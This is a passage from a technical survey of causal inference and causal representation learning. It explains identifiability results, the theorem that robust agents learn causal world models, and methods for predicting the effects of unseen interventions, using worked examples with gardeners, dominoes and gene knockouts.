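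Someone with the full causal model could get the right answer in both situations by changing one equation and applying Bayes' rule again. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly recommend using a backward model, which infers causes from effects, to generate hypotheses, and a causal model to check whether each hypothesis would have produced the observation. For example, a doctor may suspect a disease from a fever and then ask whether it would also explain the rash. The arithmetic above is good evidence that a fixed backward model will fail after some interventions. But a network could also learn to adjust its predictions if its training data contained enough campaigns and hospitals, so searching through hypotheses may not be the only remedy.

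### Can training find the right model anyway?

The results so far concern what the data determine. But learning methods also have inductive biases, which are tendencies to select some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Most people would choose f over g because f is simpler, and many learning methods would too.

These biases can be useful. Reizinger and colleagues trained a Transformer, the usual type of network behind language models, on the language of a's and b's. It completed 43.7% of the impossible prompts with matching numbers of both letters, although the loss did not reward this. But they also trained two other Transformers with additional examples, which were helpful for one and misleading for the other. All three reached the same test loss but extrapolated very differently.

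The reply is right that equal fit does not make a trained model wrong about new interventions, and in practice the model may often be right. But that depends on whether its bias matches how the world works, which the test loss does not measure. If the true function is g, a preference for simplicity gives the wrong answer.

*Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) argues that probability theory can handle causal questions without special notation such as Pearl's do-operator, although people often conclude the opposite from these examples. In one example from the paper, people with worse headaches take more aspirin, and worse headaches also last longer. In the data, headaches may therefore last longer for people who took more aspirin, even if aspirin helps.

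Their solution is to use one probability distribution for both the world in which people choose their own dose and the world in which somebody assigns it. The two worlds have separate variables for severity, dose and duration, but they assume that the distribution of severity is the same in both, as is the distribution of duration given severity and dose. Only the way people get their dose differs. Ordinary probability theory then gives the effect of an assigned dose, without a do-operator. In their model, the average duration is proportional to the dose raised to the power −c, where c is the strength of the drug, so with c = 1, doubling the dose halves the average duration.

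This is convincing as a point about notation, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues claim no more than that. They say that the causal toolbox is useful but not necessary, and that much of the dispute comes from using "statistical" to mean "concerned only with correlations". They also accept that causal questions need substantial modelling assumptions.

In the police example, we have to assume either that the distribution of crime given officers stays the same after the city hires more officers, or that the distribution of officers given crime would have stayed the same had the city not interfered. We can express either assumption in ordinary probability theory, but the original data don't show which is right. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a related warning that two graphs implying the same independences are interchangeable for describing the data, but may imply different effects of an intervention,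 as an arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to X do.

### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

If fitting data does not give a system a causal model, good inductive biases can make up for this only to a limited extent. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes good decisions after a sufficiently large range of interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

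In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent makes a decision, sometimes after observing part of its environment, and receives a score called utility. Its regret is the amount by which its average utility falls short of the best possible. Before each decision, somebody intervenes on the environment and tells the agent which intervention it was. Richens and Everitt consider "local" interventions, which change a variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a constant or adding 2 to it, and mixtures, in which a local intervention is chosen at random.

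The proof shows how to read the causal model off the agent's decisions. Suppose a gardener guesses whether the lawn will be wet and scores a point for a correct guess. We want to know the probability p that the lawn is wet when somebody turns the sprinkler on, but we can only watch the gardener's guesses. We tell him that one of two things will happen:

- With probability q, somebody turns the sprinkler on.
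- With probability 1 − q, somebody also puts a cover over the lawn, which keeps it completely dry.

The probability of a wet lawn is then qp. The best guess is "wet" if this is above one half and "dry" if it is below. So we vary q and look for the point at which the gardener changes his guess. If he changes at q = 0.625, then 0.625 × p = 0.5, and p = 0.8. (If p were below one half, we would replace the cover with something that guarantees a wet lawn.)

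We can then do the same with the sprinkler off. If the answer is 0.3, we have learned that the sprinkler affects the lawn, and by how much, without asking the gardener anything about causes. Richens and Everitt extend the method one variable at a time, working backwards from the utility, until they have recovered the graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility.

The recovered model is exact if the agent has zero regret. When the regret is small, errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the model may lack weak causal relations. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after any of these interventions.

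The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, which again means all except a set of measure zero. The exceptions are finely tuned. For example, a variable might change how much the utility varies without ever changing its average, so a perfect agent could ignore it. The other assumptions matter more:

- The agent must do well after every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including variables that it cannot observe.
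- At least some of these changes must alter the best decision, since otherwise the agent could always do the same thing.
- The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that its utility depends on. A weather forecaster satisfies this condition, but a robot that moves objects around does not.

The theorem's main limitation is that it requires an agent to cope with so many interventions. Such an agent can already handle every local intervention on its environment, so it is not very surprising that its decisions contain a causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer interventions would have learned part of the model, but their theorem does not establish which part. Passing a test on fifty held-out interventions is some evidence that a model has causal knowledge, but not proof.

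The theorem also does not imply that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data do not determine the causal model, the agent cannot learn it and so cannot be robust. Anti-causal prediction is one of their examples. To handle interventions on both the disease and the fever, a diagnostic model has to represent which causes which, and the original patient records do not in general contain that information. Records from after a vaccination campaign might contain it, even without diagnoses. If fewer people have a fever once fewer have the disease, fever is probably the effect.

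The recovered model is also only interventional. It gives the probability of recovery with and without the drug, but does not determine whether Y := U or Y := X xor U. An agent could therefore be perfectly robust in the sense of the theorem and still be unable to identify which individual patients the drug would have saved.

*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that relaxes the assumptions and extends the result to "mediated" tasks, in which the agent's decision affects the relevant parts of the environment.

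### From new environments to new goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must know if its environment stays the same but its goals change. Their agents act over many steps and can see the whole state of their environment. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, such as reaching the workshop, picking up a tool and then repairing a machine. Its depth is the length of the sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ for goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

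The theorem concerns a world model in a particular sense, namely the probability P of each possible next state given the current state and the agent's action. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can query the agent with enough goals can recover each P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with P = 0.5 and an optimal agent, goals of depth 51 guarantee an error of at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds half as often as an optimal one needs goals of depth 101 for the same guarantee. Relative to P, the guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error at depth 51 could be about six times as large as P, so an agent may be very capable and still know little about unlikely outcomes.

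The proof again relies on choices between two options. Suppose a robot can aim to open a stiff door either at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times. A competent robot will choose the aim it is more likely to achieve. By changing the number 30 and noting where the robot switches, we can estimate how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues prove that neither this method nor any other works for agents that only care about the immediate next step, because such an agent can be optimal while we learn nothing about these probabilities from its behaviour.

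They also tested the idea on a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

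A world model of this kind predicts the results of the agent's own actions, but counterfactual generalisation requires more. Richens and colleagues give the example of an environment with two variables, X and Y, where X affects Y within the same time step. An agent that knows the probability of each next pair of values can plan perfectly for any goal. But almost any such set of probabilities is also compatible with Y affecting X. If somebody outside the environment changed X directly, the agent might not know whether Y would change.

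## What does it take to recover the causal variables from raw data?

In the examples so far, the variables were known, and two models differed in how those variables affect one another. With photographs, we must first identify the variables, which is hard because very different sets of variables can account for the same images equally well.

### Why observations are not enough

The oldest results come from independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, such as several voices on one recording, into independent sources. The method works if the mixing is linear and at most one source follows a normal distribution, but it fails if the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) recounts how Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed this failure in 1999, using a procedure that always returns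 independent sources, whether or not they are the true ones. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces the procedure to the mathematician Georges Darmois in 1952.

In the weather station example, the first source can be altitude and the second can be each station's temperature percentile among stations at the same altitude. At every altitude the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, so altitude and percentile are independent. Starting instead with temperature, or with altitude plus ten times temperature, would also produce two independent sources, so independence alone is not enough to identify the right ones.

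Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a stronger version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any set of independent latent variables, infinitely many other sets have the same distribution and generate the same data, yet each of their variables depends on all of the original ones.

The simplest case is a rotation. Suppose some images show a ball and a lamp. The ball's position, z₁, and the lamp's brightness, z₂, are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Now define two other variables:

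w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

On a scatter plot, this turns the cloud of points by 45 degrees. The cloud is round, so it looks the same afterwards, and w₁ and w₂ are also independent standard normal variables. A decoder can turn them into images by first undoing the rotation:

z₁ = (w₁ − w₂)/√2

z₂ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2

It then draws the ball and the lamp as before. Both models produce the same images with the same frequencies, so no number of photographs can distinguish them. But if someone mistakes w₁ for the ball's position and raises it by 1, both true variables rise by 1/√2, or about 0.71. The ball moves less far than intended, and the lamp gets brighter.

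The example is easiest with normal variables but does not require them. If the variables are uniform, we can convert each to a normal variable, rotate, and convert back. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes a general family of such maps, which mix the variables while leaving their joint distribution unchanged.

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues covers only independent variables, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones. Causal structure adds a further ambiguity, because a model could use the noise terms as its variables, with no arrows between them. In the weather station example, its variables would be U and V instead of altitude and temperature, and the structural equations would become part of its decoder.

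Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have helpful structure, but a learning method needs biases that match that structure. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

### Holding a variable still

Interventions supply some of the missing information. Suppose someone nails the ball in place and takes a second set of photographs while the lamp varies. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) trains an encoder on both sets and requires one of its outputs to stay constant on the second. The encoder gets no information about which variable the experimenter fixed, or at what value. The ball's position meets the requirement, but the rotated variable w₁ does not, because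 it still changes with the lamp.

Constancy alone would not be enough, because the ball's distance from the nail multiplied by a positive function of the lamp's brightness is also zero throughout the second set, but depends on the lamp everywhere else. To exclude such cases, Ahuja and colleagues assume that the mixing function is a polynomial that maps different latent states to different images, and they use a polynomial of the same degree as the decoder. The latent variables must also vary in every direction, rather than lying along a curve, and those not intervened on must still do so during the intervention. The method requires no assumptions about the causal graph or the shape of the distributions.

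The proof has two steps. The first shows that each learned variable is a weighted sum of the true ones plus a constant. With a single latent variable z and a quadratic mixing function, the image is quadratic in z and also quadratic in the learned variable ẑ. Matching the two requires both ẑ and ẑ² to be at most quadratic in z. If ẑ contained a z² term, ẑ² would contain z⁴, so ẑ must be linear in z. For the ball and the lamp, the learned variable therefore has the form

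ẑ = e·z₁ + a·z₂ + b.

The second step uses the photographs of the nailed ball. In these, z₁ is constant and z₂ is not, so ẑ can be constant only if a = 0. ẑ then gives the ball's position in unknown units and with an unknown zero, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperature with different units and zeros. One such intervention on each variable recovers all of them in this sense, in an unknown order.

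Sometimes the support makes interventions unnecessary. If the true variables are bounded and each can take its full range whatever the values of the others, the support is a rectangle. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, with a polynomial mixing function, it is then enough to find learned variables whose support is also a rectangle, even if the variables are correlated. The dice from the first section show why this condition rules out rotations. The values of two dice fill a square, but their sum and difference, which are a rotated and stretched version of those values, fill a diamond. The support of normal variables has no edges, so this method can't be used in the example of the ball and the lamp.

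Real cameras do not map causal variables to images through a polynomial function. For general smooth mixing functions, the variable has to be fixed at many different values, and the recovery is only approximate. In simulated images of two balls with nonlinear causal relations, the average correlation between learned and true coordinates rose from about 0.20 with one fixed value per coordinate to 0.71 with nine.

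### Several datasets from unknown interventions

Many experiments shift the distribution of a variable without holding it still, and the experimenter may not know which variable has changed. This is the problem that von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, address. They let the structural equations and the mixing function take almost any smooth form, but they make strong assumptions about the data:

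- The mixing function is invertible and the same in every dataset.
- Each intervention affects one variable, cuts it off from its causes and gives it a new distribution.
- The number of latent variables is known, and causal effects along different paths never cancel exactly.
- For each variable there are two datasets, from two different interventions on it. The learner knows which datasets belong together but not which variable they concern.

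The last condition might hold if a laboratory ran the same procedure at two settings of an unlabelled dial.

The proof compares the two datasets in a pair. Suppose this time that the ball's position affects the lamp's brightness. In one dataset the experimenter draws the position from a normal distribution with mean 0, and in the other from one with mean 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The probability density of an image is a product of three factors: the density of the ball's position, the density of the lamp's brightness given that position, and a term from the mixing function. Only the first factor differs between the datasets, so the other two cancel in the ratio:

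p₂(x)/p₁(x) = exp(z₁ − ½)

This ratio depends only on the ball's position, and with enough images we could estimate it without knowing any of the latent variables. If a learned model attributes the difference to a single variable, the ratio must depend on that variable alone. The rotated variables violate this condition because z₁ = (w₁ − w₂)/√2 involves both of them. Because the ratio always rises with z₁, the learned variable must be a one-to-one function of the ball's position. The arrows then follow from which variables still depend on each other after an intervention. If the lamp's brightness varies with the ball's position even when the experimenter chooses that position at random, the ball affects the lamp.

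For two latent variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues need only one intervention on each, plus a dataset from the undisturbed system. The cancellation is then less complete. If the experimenter randomises the lamp, the ratio to the undisturbed data still contains the old density of brightness given position, which depends on the ball as well. A wrong model that attributes each intervention to the wrong variable could therefore, in principle, still fit the data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the old and new mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other, which they argue should hold for mechanisms chosen at random.

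In their simulations of 50 such systems, the model with the correct graph and intervention targets usually fitted new data best, and no other model recovered the variables. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, aim to recover only the latent graph in a class of measurement models. They need at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable and do not need to know the number of hidden variables.

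The remaining ambiguity is larger than with a polynomial. The learned variables may be in a different order from the true ones, and each may have a scale that is stretched in some places and compressed in others. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that interventional data can never remove this ambiguity, because for any intervention on the true variables, an intervention on the same number of rescaled variables produces the same images. The graph, apart from its labels, and a measure of how strongly each variable influences the next can still be recovered.

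### Pairs of images before and after a change

Brehmer and colleagues use a third kind of information: pairs of images of a scene, one taken before an intervention and one after. The intervention gives one variable a new random value, while the noise terms of all the other variables stay the same. The learner does not know which variable the intervention targeted.

Here too the mixing function must be smooth and invertible, and an intervention must cut its target off from its causes. Each intervention targets at most one variable, and every variable must be a target in some of the pairs. Each variable's noise must also be recoverable from its value and the values of its causes. Under these conditions, the distribution of pairs determines the variables and the whole structural causal model, again up to order and rescaling. Brehmer and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a row of dominoes.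 One model might number the stones from the front and record whether each is standing, while an equivalent model might number them from the back and record whether each has fallen.

Counting dimensions gives the idea of the proof. With n latent variables, the first image can vary in n ways, and the second adds only one more, the new value of the changed variable. The pairs for each target therefore lie on a separate lower-dimensional surface in the space of all possible pairs. In the original example, where the ball and the lamp are independent, moving the ball changes z₁ but not z₂. It changes both of the rotated variables, w₁ and w₂, so they put the pairs on the wrong surfaces. Any acceptable set of learned variables must match each true target to one learned target. Because the new value is independent of everything in the first image, its learned counterpart must be too, so it cannot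 depend on the other variables.

Such pairs show the same case with and without an intervention, which is information from the third level of Pearl's hierarchy, so they are harder to obtain than separate datasets. Two frames of a video may approximate such a pair if little else happens between them. The assumption about noise also matters. Brehmer and colleagues note that almost any structural causal model can be rewritten to satisfy it without changing the model's interventional distributions, but the rewriting can change the distribution of pairs. The two equations in the first section that gave 9 and 7 for the same case differ in this way.

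### What stays the same

Each of these methods relies on something that an intervention does not change. In pairs of images, some latent values are the same before and after the intervention. Across datasets from different interventions, variables that are not downstream of the change keep the same distribution. In a video, the unaffected variables still depend on the previous frame in the same way. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) turns this observation into a general theorem and derives 30 earlier results from it.

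The theorem concerns a block of latent variables with some such invariance. The learned block must have the same invariance and keep all the information in the true block, and mixing in any variable from outside the block must break the invariance. The learned block then contains exactly the information in the true block. For example, if a lamp and a door stay the same while a ball moves, the encoder can separate the lamp and the door from the ball, but it may mix the lamp and the door together. Separating those two takes another dataset in which one changes and the other does not. The ball is not in general recoverable from this invariance, though it may be if it is independent of the lamp and the door and the encoder discards no information.

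The theorem does not require the invariance to come from an intervention. To demonstrate this, Yao and colleagues simulated a chain in which z₁ affects z₂ and z₂ affects z₃. They then gave z₂ a new distribution while z₃ kept responding to the old values of z₂, which no longer appeared in the data. This makes no sense as an intervention, because z₃ should respond to the new values of z₂, and they call it a "nintervention". An encoder trained in the usual way still recovered the block of z₁ and z₃. Its outputs explained about 86% of the variation in z₁ and 87% in z₃, compared with 7% in z₂.

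Yao and colleagues conclude that finding the variables does not require causal assumptions, although learning the graph often does. This makes the methods more widely useful, but it also means that recovering variables successfully is poor evidence that they are causal.

### What makes a learned variable causal?

Jørgensen and colleagues, whose dialogue between Sofia and Omar appeared earlier, extend this point. Someone defending a learned variable can avoid refutation as Sofia did, by deciding after each experiment whether it had been a proper intervention.

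They show why this matters with an invented example about total cholesterol, which is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL. The two types are independent and have equal variance, and a score for heart disease averages 2·LDL − HDL. In data collected without any intervention, an extra unit of total cholesterol is on average half LDL and half HDL, so the score is higher by 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease fits these data and predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise the score by 0.5. But a treatment that raises the total by adding one unit of LDL raises the score by 2 on average.

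If the treatment counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, the model is wrong. A defender could say that the treatment also intervened on heart disease, because it changed the relation between the total and the score. But the same defence would save the model from any result.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any rule for classifying actions that meets four reasonable-sounding requirements allows this defence. One of the four is that an action counts as an intervention whenever its results match the model's prediction for that intervention. Ruling out the defence therefore means giving up at least one requirement. We could recognise only perfect interventions, count any action that sets a variable correctly as an intervention on it even if other variables also change, or count only the simplest action that has the required effect on the variable. All three options allow experiments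 to refute a model, but with a wide enough range of actions they may also rule out models that most people would consider sensible.

A method can recover the true variables and still mispredict the effect of a new action. Suppose A affects B, and a method learns both variables correctly from undisturbed data and one intervention on each. In the learned model, raising the mean of A by 1 raises the mean of B by 0.5. An action absent from training raises both means by 1. Under the second rule above, this action counts as an intervention on A, so the model wrongly predicts that the mean of B will rise by 0.5.

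The new action may also have changed B's mechanism, but this is obvious only to someone who already trusts the model. The identifiability theorems make assumptions about the interventions in the training data, whereas the claim that a variable is causal also covers actions that nobody has tried. The theorems are still correct, but the claim "this learned variable is causal" can be tested only if someone specifies, before seeing the results, which actions count as interventions on it.

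The same perspective leads to a smaller disagreement about scale. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say that nobody can predict the exact outcomes of interventions when the scale of the variables is arbitrary. Jørgensen and colleagues answer that setting a learned variable to 3 means acting so that the encoder then returns 3, and that predicting the result is no harder than with the true variable. This seems right for interventions specified in the model's own units, but someone who wants to move the ball ten centimetres would first need some images with measured positions to calibrate the scale.

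### Beyond the training data

Some interventions remain unpredictable even when the variables are correct and their meaning is agreed. Yao and colleagues distinguish between giving a new value to a variable that changed during training and intervening on one that stayed fixed throughout training. The second is harder because, without further conditions, the encoder may not have isolated that variable.

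New latent values outside the support of the training data pose a separate problem. The guarantees of Ahuja and colleagues apply to values within that support. Von Kügelgen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every combination of values can occur in every dataset, but a finite set of photographs still covers a limited range.

An encoder that reads altitude and temperature perfectly from photographs of weather stations at altitudes up to 2,000 metres might misread a photograph of a station at 3,000 metres, because its training included no such scenes. Even if we give the model the altitude, its temperature prediction is still a guess, as with the functions f and g in the previous section.

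## Under which assumptions can the outcome of an unseen intervention be predicted?

Every method for predicting the outcomes of unseen interventions needs an assumption that connects the new case to the data. Similarly, we could predict the temperature above the highest weather station if we knew that air cools by the same amount with every extra hundred metres. The right assumption depends on what is new about the intervention, which may be an untested dose, an untested combination of familiar changes, or a scene that has never been recorded.

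### New values of an action

*Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, or *Rep4Ex* for short, deals with an experimenter who can vary an action A, such as the dose of a drug, and wants to know the average outcome at a dose outside the training range. The dose changes some latent variables Z, such as the state of a patient's cells. Z produces the measurements X, such as microscope images, and also affects the outcome Y:

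A := ε

Z := MA + V

X := g(Z)

Y := ℓ(Z) + U

The matrix M is unknown but fixed, so the average of Z changes linearly with the dose. The functions g and ℓ can be nonlinear, but g must map different latent states to different measurements. V and U may depend on each other, which allows for hidden common causes of Z and Y. The action must be independent of V and U, as it is when the experimenter chooses doses at random. V must also be able to take any value.

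The paper proves that fitting a curve to the outcomes at the training doses and extending it cannot work in general. Two models of this form can agree on the average outcome at every training dose and disagree beyond them, as f and g did earlier. The paper's solution uses the fact that Z varies more widely than the dose does.

Suppose for now that we can measure Z. Let Z := A + V, where V follows a standard normal distribution, let Y := Z² + U, and let the training doses A run from −1 to 1 on some scale. Although a dose of 2 never occurs in training, Z = 2 does, for example when A = 1 and V = 1. We can therefore learn from the training data how Y depends on Z, and then average over the values Z would take at the new dose. The average of Z² = (2 + V)² is then 4 + 1 = 5.

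Hidden common causes make this harder. In the training data, Z tends to be high when V is high, so if V also goes with better outcomes, a regression of Y on Z attributes some of V's effect to Z. The paper addresses this with the control function, a method from econometrics. We regress Z on A, use the residual as an estimate of V, and fit Y as the sum of a function of Z and a function of V. We can separate the two functions because different combinations of A and V produce the same Z. For example, Z is 2 when A = 1 and V = 1, but also when A = 0 and V = 2, so any difference in average outcome between these cases must come from V.

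In the actual problem, Z is latent, so an encoder has to estimate it from X. The paper requires the encoder's average output at each training dose to be a linear function of the dose. If the encoder returned Z³ in the example above, its average output at dose a would be a³ + 3a, which is not linear, so the requirement excludes that encoder. The encoder must also keep all the information in Z, because one that returned the same number for every image would still meet the linearity requirement. Under some smoothness conditions, the encoders that meet both requirements are exactly those that recover Z up to an affine transformation, which can shift, stretch and mix the latent variables linearly. Even a short range of doses is enough in theory, because V spreads Z over all possible values, so the average at each dose depends on the encoder's output at every value of Z.

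The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Train an encoder and decoder to reconstruct the measurements, with a penalty if the encoder's average output is not linear in the action.
2. Regress the encoder's output on the action and keep the residuals.
3. Fit the outcome as a function of the encoder's output plus a function of the residual.
4. For a new action, use the regression from step 2 to predict the encoder's average output. Add each observed residual to it in turn, apply the first function from step 3, and average the results. A constant correction makes the average right on the training data.

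The experiments used only simulated data. In one, the true outcome function was ℓ(z) = −2z + 10 sin(z), and the method had 10,000 observations. An ordinary neural network that predicted the outcome directly from the action failed outside the training range. The new method's predictions improved as the range of training actions widened from ±0.2 to ±0.7, and were nearly perfect at ±1.2. In another experiment, with up to ten latent variables, training actions lay between −1 and 1 and test actions between −3 and −1. The method's errors were far smaller than the ordinary network's and about the same as those of a version that received the true Z.

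The simulations satisfied the assumptions by design, but real drugs may not. A drug's effect on cells often levels off, so a relation that is linear at the tested doses may stop being linear just above them. The assumption about V is also demanding. In the example with Z := A + V, predicting the outcome of a dose of 6 requires data with Z around 6. Even at the highest training dose, V would have to be about 5, a value that a standard normal variable exceeds less than once in three million cases. Without V, as in the example of f and g, the training data cover only the latent values that the training actions produce, so the method cannot extrapolate.

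The paper covers only interventions on A and treats direct interventions on latent variables as ill-defined. This restriction avoids the dispute between Sofia and Omar because the experimenter chose and recorded every action.

### New combinations of known interventions

Suppose a cell culture grows by 10 units if nobody disturbs it, by 6 if we switch off gene A, and by 7 if we switch off gene B. We want to know how much it will grow with both genes off.

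- If the effects add, the culture loses 4 units and then another 3, which leaves 3.
- If they multiply, growth falls to 60% and then to 70% of that, which gives 10 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 4.2.
- If switching off A completely masks the effect of B, growth stays at 6.

All three answers fit the single knockouts, so repeating those experiments will not help us choose between them. We need to assume something about how the genes interact.

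Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues express this assumption as a list of which interventions interact with which. They write the distribution of the measurements as a product of factors, each of which depends on only some of the interventions. One of their examples has three interventions, which we can take to be knockouts:

p(x; σ₁, σ₂, σ₃) ∝ f₁(x; σ₁, σ₂) · f₂(x; σ₂, σ₃)

As before, σ is 1 for a gene that is off, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Genes 1 and 2 can interact in any way, and so can genes 2 and 3, but no factor contains both gene 1 and gene 3. If the laboratory has never switched off all three, it can still work out what would happen:

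p(x; 1, 1, 1) ∝ p(x; 1, 1, 0) · p(x; 0, 1, 1) / p(x; 0, 1, 0)

The rule holds because, when each term on the right is written as a product of its two factors, everything cancels except f₁ with genes 1 and 2 off and f₂ with genes 2 and 3 off. If x records only whether a cell survives, the same rule applies to the odds. Suppose the odds of survival are 4 to 1 with gene 2 off, 1 to 1 with genes 1 and 2 off, and 2 to 1 with genes 2 and 3 off. With all three off, the odds are 1 × 2 / 4 = 0.5, so a third of the cells survive.

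We can also apply the rule to genes A and B by putting them in separate factors. The double-knockout distribution is then the product of the two single-knockout distributions, divided by the distribution for undisturbed cells and rescaled. If these three distributions are normal with the same spread, the result is normal with a mean of 3, the additive answer. But if growth is a count that follows a Poisson distribution, the result is Poisson with a mean of 4.2, the multiplicative answer. So once we assume separate factors, the shape of the single-knockout data determines whether we add or multiply the effects. Masking requires a factor that contains both genes, and then we can only learn the outcome by measuring the double knockout.

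Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues prove that a laboratory can predict the outcome of every combination of interventions if, for each factor, it has tested all combinations of that factor's interventions while leaving everything else alone. If ten genes are in ten separate factors, data from undisturbed cells and the ten single knockouts are enough to predict all 1,024 combinations. The theorem also requires the pattern of shared factors to be tree-like, but a second, algebraic result covers other patterns. For example, if every pair among three genes may interact but there is no three-way interaction, the results for any seven of the eight combinations determine the result for the eighth.

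All the distributions must have the same support, because the rule divides one by another. The method needs no causal graph, and it allows feedback loops and hidden common causes, both of which occur often in cells. But researchers must know which interventions share a factor. They could try to learn this from their data, though they would then have to assume that independences in the experiments they have done also hold in the experiments they haven't done.

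Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues built simulators from data on protein signalling and on a gene network in the bacterium *E. coli*. They trained each method on the undisturbed system and single interventions, then had it predict the effects of combined interventions. Factor models usually did best when the simulator was itself a factor model, while a model with the correct causal graph did best when the simulator followed that graph. On the *E. coli* data, a general-purpose algorithm that received only the list of interventions did surprisingly well, and its predictions almost matched those of a linear regression. It did less well on the protein data, where the effects were further from additive. Knowing the factors is therefore most useful when interventions interact strongly, but mistakes about the factors also do the most harm in that case.

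### Combinations that act on latent variables

*Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that learns the latent variables on which the interventions act, so it does not need a list of interactions. The method trains on data from the undisturbed system and from soft interventions, each on one unknown latent variable. Every latent variable must be targeted at least once, and the mixing function must be a polynomial, as in the recovery theorem of Ahuja and colleagues. The method works without paired measurements from before and after an intervention. This is essential in biology, because measuring a cell often destroys it.

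Another assumption rules out certain cancellations. Suppose U₁ affects U₂ through the equation U₂ := U₁ + noise. Raising U₁ by 1 raises U₂ by 1 on average but does not change U₂ − U₁. A model with U₂ and U₂ − U₁ as its variables could then fit the data with the arrow pointing the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues assume that no such linear combination cancels an effect, and show that this assumption holds for a large class of nonlinear models. With one more assumption about direct links, the data determine the latent graph and which interventions share a target.

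The data still do not determine the latent variables, because with soft interventions we can always add an upstream variable to a downstream one and fit the data equally well. This ambiguity does not affect predictions about combinations of interventions. Let U₂ := 0.5U₁ + noise, and suppose that one intervention adds 1 to U₁ while another adds 2 to U₂. To predict their joint effect, we change both equations. If the noise terms average zero, the mean of U₁ becomes 1 and the mean of U₂ becomes 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5. Now suppose the learned model uses W = U₁ + U₂ in place of U₂. Then W := 1.5U₁ + noise, and the predicted mean of W is 1.5 × 1 + 2 = 3.5. Subtracting the mean of U₁ gives 2.5 again, and the predicted measurements are the same.

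The theorem covers only combinations of interventions with different targets. If genes A and B both act on the same latent variable, as two genes with the same function may well do, the theorem does not apply to the double knockout. The changed mechanism must also be known at the values that the other intervention produces. If U₁ stayed between −1 and 1 when the laboratory changed the mechanism of U₂, the new mechanism's behaviour is unknown when another intervention moves U₁ to 5.

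Zhang and colleagues applied their method to data from an experiment that had activated one or two of 105 genes in human cells and recorded the activity of 5,000 genes. They trained the model on undisturbed cells and single activations, and held out all 112 double activations. The average R² of the predictions was 0.98 over all 5,000 genes, and 0.88 over the 20 genes whose activity changed most. The lower figure is more informative, since most genes respond little to any one intervention and are easy to predict. For some pairs, the model generated the wrong subpopulations of cells. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these may be pairs whose effects are not additive, but did not establish this.

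### New scenes from familiar objects

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, make a similar assumption about images. Their decoder gives each object its own block of latent variables, draws each object separately, and adds the results:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

Imagine two balls on a black background. The training images include each ball in the upper half of the picture, but never both at once. If images are additive, we can calculate the missing image pixel by pixel:

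image(high, high) = image(high, low) + image(low, high) − image(low, low)

This is the sum that gave 6 + 7 − 10 = 3 for the double knockout. A learned model has to find the two blocks without being told which ball is where. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that if the true process is additive and sufficiently nonlinear, an additive decoder that reconstructs the training images perfectly must separate the balls, given some conditions on their positions. The decoder is then also correct for every combination of positions that each ball took in training, even if the combination itself never appeared. The result requires no interventions, and the balls' positions can depend on each other.

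Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theorem on small images of two balls that move up and down, leaving images with both balls high out of the training data. Additive and ordinary decoders both reconstructed the training images well, but they differed in how accurately the learned variables ranked the balls' true heights. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, the additive model scored 91.5 on average and the ordinary one 70.6. On images with both balls high, the scores were 89.5 and 73.7, and only the additive decoder could produce these images. Lachapelle and colleagues stress that separating the objects is not enough to extrapolate, since a decoder can use the right variables and still produce an arbitrary image for an unseen combination. Requiring the decoder to be additive prevents this.

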